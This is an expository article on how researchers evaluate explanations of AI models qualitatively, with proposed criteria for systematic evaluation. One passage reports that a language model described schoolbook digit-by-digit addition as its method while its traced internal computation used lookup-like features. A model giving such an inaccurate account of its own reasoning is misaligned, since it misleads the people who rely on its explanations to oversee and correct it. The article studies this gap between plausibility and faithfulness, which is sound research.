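# Systematic and informal qualitative evaluation of AI model explanations

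## Qualitative evaluation of AI explanations and how often it is informal

An explanation of an AI model presents, in terms a person can understand, how the model reasons, works or behaves. Researchers have published hundreds of methods for producing explanations, and they need to tell whether a method is any good. They can compute a score. They can also use qualitative evaluation, which means examining the explanations or watching people use them, and judging from what people see, say or write.

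The most familiar form of informal qualitative evaluation goes roughly like this. A team invents a method that draws heatmaps for an image classifier, a model that sorts photographs into categories such as "dog" or "bicycle". Its paper shows four photographs overlaid with heatmaps, and in all four the bright patch falls on the object that the classifier named. The team concludes that its method explains the classifier.

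A reader cannot tell from those pictures how many others the team looked at before it picked four, or what it would have counted as a failure. The reader also cannot tell whether the bright patches have much to do with the classifier, since a simple filter that traces outlines without using the model also lights up the dog. The conclusion may still be correct, but the evaluation is informal, meaning a judgment based on examples and impressions with no stated rule for choosing or assessing them. Researchers often call this anecdotal evidence. In a systematic evaluation, they state their claim, sample, criteria, procedure and coding (the labels they assigned to what they saw or heard) fully enough for others to repeat the work and check it.

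### The explanations that people judge

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) sorts explanations into 14 types, including decision trees and plots. People judge four kinds of explanation largely by looking at or reading them.

- A saliency map is a heatmap over an input that marks the parts said to matter for the model's output. Over a photograph it colours regions, and over a sentence it shades words.
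- A feature is a unit or direction inside a model that responds to some pattern in its input. To find out what the pattern is, researchers can generate an image that makes the feature respond as strongly as possible, and then look at the image and name what they see.
- For language models, a person or a second model reads activating examples (passages on which the feature responds) and writes a short description, such as "mentions of legal contracts".
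- A written explanation is text in which a model gives reasons for its own answer. The usual form today is the chain of thought, the step-by-step working that a language model writes out before it answers.

The types of explanation that papers study have changed over time. Nauta and colleagues found heatmaps in 21% of the papers they counted from 2014 to 2020, textual explanations in 12% and synthesised images in 5%. In a later sample, mostly from 2023 and 2024, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that 31% of papers dealt mainly with concept-based explanations, which include the features researchers extract from language models. Another 18% dealt mainly with saliency maps and other scores for parts of the input.

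### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does. An explanation can have either one without the other.

Suppose that in a set of training photographs every boat is on water and every tractor is in a field. A classifier can then learn to recognise boats by the water. If it does, a heatmap that highlights the water instead of the hull is faithful to the model, though it looks wrong to anyone who knows what a boat is. A heatmap that highlighted the hull would look more plausible but misrepresent how the model recognises boats. Nauta and colleagues note that an odd explanation may come from a fault in either the model or the explanation method, and that people cannot tell which by visual inspection.

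*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example of the opposite case, a sensible explanation that is false. Researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. They found features that work like entries in a lookup table, including one that amounts to "add something near 36 to something near 60", alongside features that calculate. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it left out the lookup and described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which a teacher would mark as correct.

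A person who judges an explanation by how sensible it looks is measuring its plausibility. Plausibility is worth measuring, since an explanation that nobody can understand has failed, but problems arise when researchers treat it as evidence of faithfulness. Some researchers object to having people judge explanations at all. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that user studies favour simple explanations close to what users already expect, and so penalise methods that follow the network more closely. This is a good objection to using people's approval as a test of faithfulness, but a much weaker objection to studying whether people can understand or use an explanation.

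### Two distinctions that writers often merge

Whether an evaluation is qualitative or quantitative is one matter, and whether it is systematic or informal is another. All four combinations exist.

The evaluation based on the four hand-picked heatmaps is qualitative and informal. The same team could have done a systematic qualitative evaluation by drawing 200 test photographs at random before making any heatmaps, writing down what would count as "on the object", "partly on it" and "off it", and giving the heatmaps to two raters who did not know which method had produced which. It would then report all 200 results, including those on which the raters disagreed. This evaluation would produce some counts, but it would still be qualitative because the counts would be based on people's judgments of pictures.

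Informal evaluations can also produce numbers. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) complain that most studies in the field use simple surveys to compare a new explanation with no explanation. They argue that almost any explanation, even an incorrect one, will raise satisfaction, so the average rating is a poor measure of quality. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of 128 papers with some form of human study did not give the number of participants. Many of the studies asked little more than whether people thought the output was explainable, yes or no, or compared the new method with an obviously worse one.

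Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, audited five explanation methods quantitatively and systematically. They trained models to predict whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA, then applied the methods, which score each position in the stretch for its importance. They took the true binding sites from an independent database. For every test sequence with a recorded site, they found the site-length window with the highest total importance score and measured its overlap with the site (0 for none, 1 for a perfect match). They describe three models in detail. For the protein CTCF, which they had chosen as an easy case, the median overlap exceeded 0.5 for all five methods. For two harder proteins, SP1 and TBP, most overlap scores were close to zero.

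Zhou and colleagues also show one example in which the explanation highlights the binding site and one in which it misses, and they report that misses were far more common for most of the proteins. An author could still have found three good-looking examples to publish, which shows why readers of the four heatmaps also need to know how often the explanations miss.

The overlap score, however, measures only plausibility, because it compares the explanation with biology and not with the model. If a model relied on the general make-up of the surrounding DNA, a faithful explanation of it could score zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness separately, by masking the positions that each method ranked highest and recording how far the model's prediction fell. Other authors often measure only plausibility. Of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 73 measured exactly one property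 of their explanations quantitatively, often agreement with prior knowledge.

Writers conflate qualitative evaluation with informal evaluation when they propose metrics as the remedy for anecdotal evidence. Zhou and colleagues do this when they call qualitative assessments "subjective and irreproducible" and recommend metrics instead. But a team that judges heatmaps by eye can still set its criteria before examining any explanations, say how it selected its examples, and report the failures, all of which Zhou and colleagues also recommend.

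### How common informal evaluation has been

The most careful count comes from Nauta and colleagues. They searched the titles of papers at twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and kept the 312 that introduced an explanation method, which they identified by hand. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% a user study (a paper could do both). Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers. The share relying on anecdote alone fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%.

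The one-in-three figure may be somewhat high because the reviewers did not read appendices, where authors often put extra tests. The title search also missed papers on explanation methods whose titles use other words, such as "saliency" or "visualizing", which could make the figure too high or too low.

A second set of figures was relabelled when a later paper cited it. According to *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024), an earlier review found that 32% of studies had no evaluation, 59% had only an "informal" user study and 9% had a thorough evaluation with well-defined metrics. That review, *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019), gives the same percentages, but describes the 59% as papers that tested the usefulness and naturalness of explanations in a user study, and the 9% as papers that used "empirical algorithmic evaluation"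 with measures devised for their own problem. It criticises the user studies for mostly involving fairly simple scenarios, not for being informal. The relabelling repeats the confusion between whether an evaluation uses people or an algorithm and whether it is informal or thorough.

The review's 62 papers, from 2008 to 2018, concern robots and software agents that explain their actions to users. Anjomshoae and colleagues deliberately left out work on interpreting machine learning models, so the figures don't apply to heatmaps or features.

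Suh and colleagues found human studies in 0.7% of the explainable AI papers they collected. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers in the Scopus database whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a near equivalent. They kept only the 253 in which a word such as "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 papers are 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of the original 18,254.

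The 0.7% figure is a lower bound rather than an estimate, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The search terms did not include "study", so the filter would have excluded an abstract that mentioned "a user study" but none of the listed phrases. The denominator also includes any paper with the right words in its abstract, whereas Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search criteria are imprecise, but reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. That would still be low, though not very far from what other reviewers have found.

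Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from recent editions of three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each paper, but compared only 25 of its answers with their own, of which 88% matched. In smaller samples from the 2025 meetings of CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing), 19% and 20% of papers had user studies. Of the 617 papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but Moshkovitz and colleagues did not examine whether the tests were sound.

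The one-in-three figure covers papers only up to 2020, and there appears to be no field-wide count for 2025 or 2026 of papers that rely on anecdotal evidence alone. The closest update is limited to genomics. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract details from 3,575 papers published from 2010 to 2025, and one of them checked 100 papers by hand, with 98% agreement. Nearly half of the studies relied on visual inspection to validate their explanations. Most reported one to three successes, typically without saying whether the authors had looked at other cases. It is unclear how well these findings apply to other fields, because biologists can compare a picture with known binding sites and marker genes, while most people who study image or language models have no such reference.

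To measure how often researchers rely on written explanations, Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the written steps reflecting the model's real computation. In some of these papers, for example, researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading its reasoning.

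Practice outside published papers is harder to observe. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. The sample was small and may over-represent enthusiasts. Fifteen respondents had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and twelve had used a quantitative metric. Five had assumed, without checking, that the explanations were correct because they matched what the respondents expected to see.

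## The criteria that make a qualitative evaluation systematic

No standards body has specified what a qualitative evaluation of explanations must contain. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, analysed 15 earlier surveys and found no generally accepted criteria for comparing explanation methods, nor any threshold at which a result counts as good enough. Each researcher therefore chooses a criterion and decides when a method has met it. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of Dagstuhl Seminar 25142, includes Timo Speith's preliminary count of nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for judging explanations, across 160 publications.

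Those properties describe a good explanation. For the conduct of a good evaluation, seven criteria have some support in the literature, though no single source lists all seven. Most of the support comes from the Dagstuhl report and two other works. One is *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a position paper on how people who study the workings of models should test their claims. The other is *Preregistering Qualitative Research* (Haven, Errington and colleagues, 2020), which contains a form for planning qualitative studies in any field. An evaluator meets the seven in roughly this order:

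| Criterion | Error it prevents | Minimum that satisfies it | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that could turn out false | Counting any result as support | One sentence that names a result which would refute the claim | Words such as "meaningful" or "focuses on", with nothing that would count against them |
| A rule for choosing examples or participants | Showing only the successes | The population, the way of selecting and the number, all fixed before anyone sees the explanations | "Representative examples" of unknown origin |
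| Criteria of judgment written before looking | Fitting the standard to the results | A dated definition of each possible verdict | A standard that shifts from one example to the next |
| A procedure another team could follow | Results that depend on unstated choices | Published model version, settings, materials and instructions | Anyone who repeats the study has to guess |
| Coded records | Remembering what was striking and forgetting the rest | A codebook, and a stored label for every case | "Participants generally felt", with no counts or transcripts |
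| Blinding and a comparison condition | Seeing what one hopes to see, or crediting an explanation with an effect it did not have | Raters who don't know which method they are rating, and one simple baseline | Inventors rate their own method, or no other method appears |
| A report of all cases, including failures | Taking the best cases for typical ones | The number of cases drawn, excluded and given each verdict | No failures, or totals that do not add up |

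### A claim that could turn out false

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos take the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper and make it their first recommendation. They complain that researchers rely too heavily on pictures, which can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not they depict the model correctly. To show how to improve a claim, they rewrite one about feature-selective neurons, single units in a network that respond to one kind of thing, such as curves.

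- **Very weak:** these neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. Nobody can say what would refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
- **Weak:** if selectivity is important, researchers should find such neurons. The search could fail, but success would prove little, since the neurons might arise by chance or do nothing useful.
- **Average:** if a network needs selectivity to reach its best accuracy, switching off selective neurons should lower the accuracy. This version names an experiment and the result it should have.
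- **Strong:** switching off neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also states a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on patterns spread over many neurons. In that case, removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

A neuron can respond to a concept without mattering much to the network's performance. Leavitt and Morcos describe a network in which researchers found a neuron that responded to sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative). When another team switched off that neuron, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

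Leavitt and Morcos overstate what their strong version achieves. They say its two experiments separate whether selectivity is necessary from whether it is sufficient, but earlier in the paper they point out that switching off single neurons in a trained network cannot show sufficiency.

A claim about pictures can be rewritten in the same way. "The maps focus on the object" leaves open which maps, how much focus and who decides. A testable version might read:

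> We will draw 200 photographs at random from the test set. Two raters who do not know which method made each map will each judge at least 80% of our maps to be "on the object". A map is on the object if more than half of its brightest tenth lies inside the outline of the object the classifier named. Maps from a filter that only traces outlines will score at least 20 percentage points lower.

The claim is false if either rater accepts only 150 of the 200 maps (75%), or if the new method scores 90% and the filter 85%, a gap of only 5 points. The filter matters because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a method that brightened the centre of every picture would score well without using the classifier. The thresholds of 80% and 20 points are arbitrary, but the team has committed to them.

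This is still a claim about plausibility. A claim about faithfulness has to include a prediction about the model, for example that covering the brightest tenth of the picture will lower the classifier's confidence more than covering a random area of the same size.

Few authors state what would undermine their claims. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) covers papers that argue for a position about machine learning, and found an explicit statement of this kind in only 0.5% of submissions. An automated classifier judged that a reader could infer one from every paper, which suggests that the classifier was lenient. The investigation proposes that authors complete one sentence, at the end of the introduction, naming an observation or experiment that would undermine their central claim. Evaluators could do this just as easily.

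In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) adopt Leavitt and Morcos's demand that claims about a model's workings be falsifiable, and add that they should be reproducible and predictive. They want engineers to be able to use these claims to repair a model, detect bad reasoning behind good answers and foresee failures. They accept the criticism of heatmaps, and say that researchers who intervene inside a model come closer to meeting these criteria.

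But they also describe three ways even interventions fall short. Changing a feature may alter several behaviours at once. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. And several different features may seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them, so a researcher can nearly always find one that fits their explanation. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets all three. Attention maps, which show how strongly a language model weights each word, meet none. These ratings appear to be informed judgments rather than measurements.

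### Choosing what to look at

Suppose an explanation method fails on 20% of cases. If a team draws five cases at random, all five will look right with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so about a third of the time readers would see no failures. The team would need to draw 14 cases to bring this probability below the customary 0.05, since it is 0.055 with 13 cases and 0.044 with 14.

In general, if a method fails on a share *p* of cases, *n* random cases all look right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The number needed grows quickly as failures become rarer:

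| Share of cases on which the method fails | Random cases needed before a perfect set has a probability below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If five randomly chosen examples are all good, the same formula rules out only failure rates above about 45% at the 5% level.

Hand-picked examples cannot rule out that a method usually fails. Suppose a method fails on 80% of cases, and a team looks at 50 maps and publishes the best five. The probability that at least five of the 50 are good is about 98%. Leavitt and Morcos warn that researchers can cherry-pick this way unintentionally, and advise them to show where their examples lie in the whole distribution.

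The arithmetic holds only if the cases are independent, and five frames from one video are closer to one example than to five. It also does not apply to kinds of input that the team never sampled, such as night-time photographs if the test set has none.

The choice of participants matters too. If 20% of users misread a heatmap, five users drawn at random will all read it correctly about a third of the time. Evaluators can seldom draw users at random, though, and many qualitative researchers would not want to. Some of the researchers Haven and colleagues consulted objected that they choose participants who vary in ways relevant to the study, and do not try to represent a population statistically. This is a sensible way to find the range of misunderstandings, but it does not let an evaluator report how common each one is.

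The form in *Preregistering Qualitative Research* has an entry for how the team will select participants and why, and another for when it will stop collecting data. Without a stopping rule, a team can stop as soon as it likes the results. The team may stop when new interviews no longer add anything, which researchers call saturation, or when the money runs out, as long as it says so beforehand.

### Criteria of judgment, including those that emerge from the data

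Without written criteria, a rater can find a reason to approve almost any saliency map. For example, a rater could approve a map that highlights a dog's ears because ears are distinctive, and also approve one that highlights the grass beside the dog because dogs are often on grass.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of what small neural networks compute, argues for setting numerical pass marks before the analysis. A researcher whose claim misses its pass mark cannot quietly replace it with a weaker claim. The researchers credit this rule with three of their most useful results, because the failures were too clear to argue away. This is their own account of their work, but it's plausible. They also dismiss pass marks for feature images as "not falsifiable", which goes too far. A claim about a feature image can fail if raters can answer "no clear pattern" and the team has said how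 many such answers would refute it.

An evaluation is harder to make systematic when nobody can write the criteria in advance, because nobody yet knows how the explanations fail or how people misread them. *Preregistering qualitative research* (Haven and Van Grootel, 2019) distinguishes prediction, where the researcher states a hypothesis before observing, from postdiction, where the hypothesis comes after the observation. Most qualitative research is postdiction. Haven and Van Grootel consider both approaches legitimate and object only when researchers present a postdiction as a prediction.

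An evaluator can do both by splitting the material:

1. Draw all 200 heatmaps at random, and set 140 of them aside without looking.
2. Study the other 60 freely, and write a codebook from what turns up, with categories such as "marks the background" or "marks a second object".
3. Freeze the codebook and date it.
4. Apply it to the 140, with an extra category for "none of these".
5. Base the claims on the 140 alone.

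The categories a team draws up from 60 heatmaps will suit those 60, so the team needs the other 140 to test whether the categories suit heatmaps in general. Engineers test a model on data it wasn't trained on for the same reason. If many of the 140 fall under "none of these", the codebook is incomplete. The team should report this and, if it wants to test the codebook again, revise it using new heatmaps.

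With interviews, the team should split the data by participant, not by remark, because one person's remarks tend to resemble one another. In a small study, splitting leaves little data for either developing the codebook or testing it. A team with 12 interviews, for example, might develop its codebook on four and have only eight left for the test. In that case, the team can reasonably record each revision of the codebook instead, which shows readers when the categories changed but doesn't give them an independent test.

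### Procedures and records that others can use

To make a heatmap evaluation repeatable, researchers need to report the exact model, the settings of the explanation method and what the raters saw. That includes the colour scale, because the same scores can look like a tight spot or a broad glow depending on where the scale cuts off. For a user study, they need to report the instructions, tasks and questions. When Haven and Van Grootel adapted a standard planning form for qualitative research, they required researchers to upload the interview guide or observation script, which had been optional.

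Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar wanted to produce study designs that other teams could reuse. Their report gives each criterion a definition, a source (the model or a person) and a type (subjective or objective). It separates perceived understanding (how well users think they understand the model) from actual understanding (how accurately they understand it). Groups at the seminar then worked out example studies.

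In the most detailed example, a nurse has one free bed in intensive care. The nurse first chooses a patient without help, then sees an AI system's ranking of the patients by urgency and makes a final choice. One group of nurses sees only the ranking. A second group also sees what would have to change for the system to rank another patient higher, and a third sees how much each piece of information contributed to the ranking. The system is right in 80% of the cases, so the researchers can count how often nurses follow good advice, reject good advice and follow bad advice. In an optional last task, the nurses predict the system's ranking for new patients.

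This is a good design because it measures what people do with an explanation instead of whether they like it. However, it is only a sketch, and the report gives no results from it. The nurse chooses among five patients in one passage and ten in another. A second example, on a hiring system, calls for six versions of a display, combining three types of explanation with two levels of a factor that the report does not name. Teams that wanted to reuse these designs would have to fill in the missing details, and would probably do so differently.

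In a third example, experts correct a model that classifies images of tumours. They see 20 images, and the paper recommends that the model should be wrong on three of them, since more errors would quickly erode the experts' trust. Each expert has only three chances to show whether an explanation helps to catch an error, so the study would need quite a few experts, who are expensive.

Coding makes the records from such a procedure usable. For each map or remark, the team stores the label, the coder's name and, ideally, the part that justified the label. The form that Haven and colleagues developed covers who will analyse the data, what coding scheme they will use and, if there is a hypothesis, what evidence will count for or against it. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to quantify wherever they can, and warn that a hypothesis nobody can quantify may be impossible to refute. Coding largely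 meets this demand because researchers can count the coded judgments, though how informative the counts are depends on how well independent coders agree.

### Blinding and comparison

Leavitt and Morcos liken visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people look at inkblots and see what is already on their minds. Blinding is the obvious remedy for this bias, but of the seven criteria, it has the least support in these sources. Leavitt and Morcos mainly recommend measurement and baselines to counter the bias. Haven and Van Grootel kept the entry for blinding in their version of the planning form, but used it to ask whether researchers take part in a setting openly or covertly. The later 13-item form has no entry for blinding.

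This is probably because the forms are meant for interviews and fieldwork, where a researcher knows whom they are talking to. Someone who rates heatmaps or reads transcripts can usually work blind. The team removes the names of the methods, uses one colour scale for all the maps and shuffles them. This may not be enough, because some methods produce smooth blobs and others scattered dots, which an experienced rater will recognise. The team can ask raters afterwards to guess which method made each map, and report how often they were right.

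A comparison condition shows what would have happened without the explanation. Engineers who improve a model after studying explanations of it might have improved it anyway. Stumpf and colleagues therefore say that researchers should compare engineers who have explanations with engineers who do not, rather than only measuring the model before and after. For pictures, Leavitt and Morcos recommend a baseline such as an outline-tracing filter.

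The baseline has to suit the claim. Almost any explanation raises satisfaction, as Shymanski and colleagues argue, so a group with no explanation is a poor comparison for a study of satisfaction. A better comparison would be a group given the explanation for a different input. If that group is just as satisfied as the group given the matching explanation, the content of the explanation made no difference to satisfaction.

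### Reporting every case

A full report accounts for every explanation the team sampled. For example, a team that sampled 200 heatmaps might exclude six because the files were damaged. Both raters might judge 150 of the rest to be on the object, 20 partly on it and 12 off it, and disagree about the remaining 12. These counts add up to 200, so readers can see that the team didn't omit any failures. The team can still print three attractive examples, provided that it also prints some of the 12 heatmaps that were off the object.

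The equivalent in interview studies is negative case analysis, in which researchers look for participants who do not fit their conclusion and discuss them. Haven and colleagues' form includes it among the strategies a team can list. An evaluator who concludes that users understood the heatmaps would describe the users who did not and try to explain why.

### Preregistration

Readers usually have only the researchers' word that they wrote the claim and the criteria first. Preregistration provides a record, because researchers write down their design and analysis plan before collecting data and put a dated copy in a public repository such as the Open Science Framework. The practice began in quantitative research, where it makes it harder for researchers to search a large dataset for a striking result and then present it as their original hypothesis.

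Haven and Van Grootel answer three objections to preregistering qualitative studies. They put the objections together themselves because few people had published any yet.

One objection to preregistration is that qualitative researchers mostly develop theories and have no hypotheses to register. Haven and Van Grootel reply that every study still has an aim, a method and some initial expectations. A second objection is that the design has to change as the study goes on. Haven and Van Grootel propose that researchers freeze a new version of the plan with each change, so that readers can follow what changed. Guidance from Keele University also recommends marking from the start which parts are planned and which may evolve. A third objection is that interpretation is personal, and no plan will make it objective. Haven and Van Grootel agree that objectivity is not the goal of qualitative research,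 and say this makes it more useful to state assumptions beforehand.

The reply to the first objection is convincing. The other two are weaker, because a series of dated versions shows when researchers changed their minds but does not prevent them from changing their minds in response to the results. This weakness matters little for most evaluations of explanations, since the evaluator has a claim to test and can register it in the ordinary way.

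Qualitative researchers already had a check similar to preregistration, the confirmability audit, in which an outside expert examines the records and decides whether the interpretation is fair. An audit takes time and money, and often begins when the study is nearly over. Preregistration is free and open to everyone, but no one is committed to reading it.

Haven and colleagues invited 295 qualitative researchers to comment on 21 items proposed for a form, and 48 took part over two rounds. They kept an item if at least 68% of respondents considered it relevant. The resulting 13 items include the research questions, selection strategy, stopping criteria, process of analysis and credibility strategies. Nineteen of the 48 participants came from the team's own contacts, and the team does not expect the form to suit all qualitative work.

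*Three steps to open science for qualitative research in psychology* (2023) also includes preregistering methods as one of its steps. The Center for Open Science describes the template as "only one step forward" and asks researchers to try it and find out where it helps. That caution fits the evidence, because Haven and colleagues asked what researchers would find useful and did not test whether preregistered studies reach better conclusions.

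Preregistration has a further weakness for heatmaps, because a team can produce 200 of them in minutes and look through them before registering its "predictions". The registration date is stronger evidence that the predictions came first if someone outside the team draws the sample after that date.

### Re-coding and repetition

When people say they have repeated a qualitative evaluation, they may mean re-coding, in which other coders analyse the same records. They may also mean repetition, in which a team runs the same procedure with new participants or examples.

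If two new raters apply the codebook to the same 200 heatmaps and reach similar verdicts, the verdicts do not depend on who the first raters were. They may still depend on which photographs were sampled, and checking that requires another 200 photographs and new maps. Re-coding takes little work if the team has kept its records, and it makes sense to do it first. If coders cannot agree about the same maps, nobody can tell whether a different result on new maps comes from the maps or from the coders.

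Neither is common. Nava Tintarev told the Dagstuhl seminar that there are few replications in explainable AI. Drawing on a series of replications with systems that make recommendations to groups of people, she said researchers need to consider the choice of baseline, the experimental procedure and the difficulty of the task.

### A repeatable procedure can measure the wrong thing

Reliability is how consistently a procedure gives the same result, and validity is whether it measures what the researchers say it measures. An evaluation can satisfy all seven criteria and be highly reliable but still support the wrong conclusion.

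Suppose the heatmaps pass the test above. Raters agree, other raters confirm their verdicts and a second set of 200 photographs gives the same result. The team has then shown that its maps are plausible. If it claims that they are faithful, it lacks evidence for that claim, and repeating the study will not provide any. *Rigor in AI* (2025) treats having appropriate evidence for one's claims as a separate kind of rigour, and warns against believing that a method determines how its results should be interpreted.

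Lee and colleagues give an example from machine translation. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and chooses the masculine "El doctor". Researchers find a neuron that controls this choice. In the example's simplified training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One researcher concludes that the neuron detects doctors, which would mean the model assigns gender by profession. Another concludes that it detects men, which would not imply bias.

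Both readings, that the neuron detects men and that it detects doctors, fit every sentence in the data, and repeating the test with similar sentences will not rule out either one. Researchers can distinguish them only with a different kind of sentence, such as one about a male teacher, to which the neuron should respond if it detects men but not if it detects doctors. Lee and colleagues conclude that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient, and that researchers also need predictions that differ between competing readings.

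Studies with users have the same problem. People may respond to the statement "I understand how the model works" the same way every time, but their response measures their confidence rather than their understanding. Stumpf and colleagues recommend that researchers also test understanding, for instance by asking people to predict what the model will do, and compare the results with people's confidence. People who wrongly believe they understand the model are likely to rely on the system too much.

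### What informal looking is good for

Looking at examples informally is still useful. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step" and object only when researchers leave it unverified. Someone browsing heatmaps may notice that the bright patch often falls on a watermark in the corner. A systematic study with fixed categories might record those maps only as "off the object", since researchers are unlikely to have written a criterion for watermarks in advance.

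A single example can also be enough to support a modest claim or refute a sweeping one. One map that misses the object refutes the claim that the maps always find it. Similarly, Stumpf and colleagues note that an explanation of one decision can alert an auditor to a fault in a system, even though it reveals little about the system as a whole.

Whoever noticed the watermarks now has a hypothesis that the classifier uses them to decide. They can test it by drawing new photographs at random, removing the watermark from each, and counting how often the classifier changes its answer. The test should exclude the photographs that led to the hypothesis.

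## Whether qualitative work can be rigorous, and by whose standard

Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and displays a bar chart of what raised or lowered the estimate. A research team interviews 12 clinicians about the chart, and one nurse says she looks at the bars to see whether the model "knows about the dialysis". An engineer on the team codes her remark as "checks the model's inputs". A colleague who used to work on a ward codes it as "looks for a known blind spot", because she thinks the nurse means that the model tends to misjudge dialysis patients.

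Some researchers would say the codes are badly defined and rewrite them until the coders agreed. Others would go back and ask the nurse what she meant. Still others would see nothing to fix, since the former ward worker knows something the engineer doesn't. These responses come from different views of what makes qualitative research rigorous.

An evaluator has to choose between these standards before collecting data, partly for practical reasons. Measuring agreement requires a codebook and a second coder. Going back to the nurse requires her consent to further contact. A record of how the researchers' ideas changed has to begin on the first day, because people remember their earlier expectations poorly. The choice also determines which criteria a reviewer can fairly apply to the finished study.

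### Reliability that can be measured

Most computer scientists start from positivism, which *Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study* (Meyer and Dykes, 2019) describes as the view that there is a single reality that researchers can know objectively. On this view, the results of a rigorous study should not depend on who carried it out.

The best argument for measuring reliability is that readers cannot otherwise tell how much a finding depends on who coded the data. Suppose the interviews contain 60 remarks about the chart. One coder decides that clinicians are checking the model's inputs in 30 of them, and another finds only 12. Working alone, the first coder would report that half the remarks were about checking inputs and the second would report a fifth, and neither paper would look wrong by itself. Having both people code the remarks reveals the disagreement, and an agreement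 statistic, usually corrected for chance, measures its size.

A code can have high agreement and still not be useful. Coders will agree almost perfectly about whether a remark mentions the chart, for example, but we learn little from that. They can also reach agreement on harder codes by dropping the distinctions they found difficult.

*Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) examines how often researchers who study people's use of computers report statistics on agreement between coders. Only about one in nine of the qualitative papers sampled from 2016 to 2018 reported them. According to its guidance, agreement matters when the codes are themselves the result, for instance because the researchers count them, or when several people divide the material and need to label it the same way. It matters much less when coding is a step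 towards a theory or a set of themes, and the researchers will discard or rework the codes as they go.

In studies of that kind, insisting on agreement can do harm. If the engineer outranks the former ward worker, or has another engineer on his side, the team may settle on "checks the model's inputs" and lose the more interesting reading, even though the final agreement score would be high.

### Lincoln and Guba's equivalents

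Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln, who worked on the evaluation of educational programmes, wanted standards for studies of people in their ordinary surroundings. Guba (1981) wrote an early paper on how to judge the trustworthiness of such studies, and the pair developed the criteria in their book *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). Lincoln and Guba (1988), in *Criteria for Assessing Naturalistic Inquiries as Reports*, explain that they introduced new terms to make clear that the conventional ones did not fit this kind of research. Each term still has a conventional counterpart:

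| Criterion | Counterpart | Practice that serves it | In the study of the bar chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Internal validity | Long contact with the setting, a search for contrary cases, and checking interpretations with participants | The team asks the nurse whether she meant that the model misjudges dialysis patients |
| Transferability | External validity | A description detailed enough for readers to compare the setting with their own | The report describes the ward, the staff's training and the point at which the chart appears |
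| Dependability | Reliability | An outside auditor reviews the researchers' decisions and their reasons | The auditor asks why the team merged two codes after the sixth interview |
| Confirmability | Objectivity | An auditor traces the conclusions back to the data | The auditor follows "clinicians look for blind spots" back to particular remarks |

Guba and Lincoln (2001), in *Guidelines and Checklist for Constructivist (aka Fourth-Generation) Evaluation*, call checking with participants the most important practice for supporting credibility. This checking is good at catching misunderstandings, and would probably settle what the nurse meant about dialysis. She is a less reliable source on why she acted as she did last Tuesday, and she may agree with the researcher's version to be polite. She is not an authority on how the model works, so if she confirms that the bars show what the model relies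 on, the team learns only what she believes.

Searching for contrary cases also helps researchers revise their conclusions. If one doctor never looks at the chart, the team can no longer say that clinicians use it to look for blind spots, and has to work out how the doctor differs from the nurse. The textbook publisher EdTech Books says extensive use of this method is rare in single studies and more to be expected in a series on the same subject. It also describes a check on the researchers, who record what they expected to find and how those expectations changed. A team that finds only what it expected loses credibility. The record is somewhat like preregistration, except that researchers are meant to update it as their expectations change.

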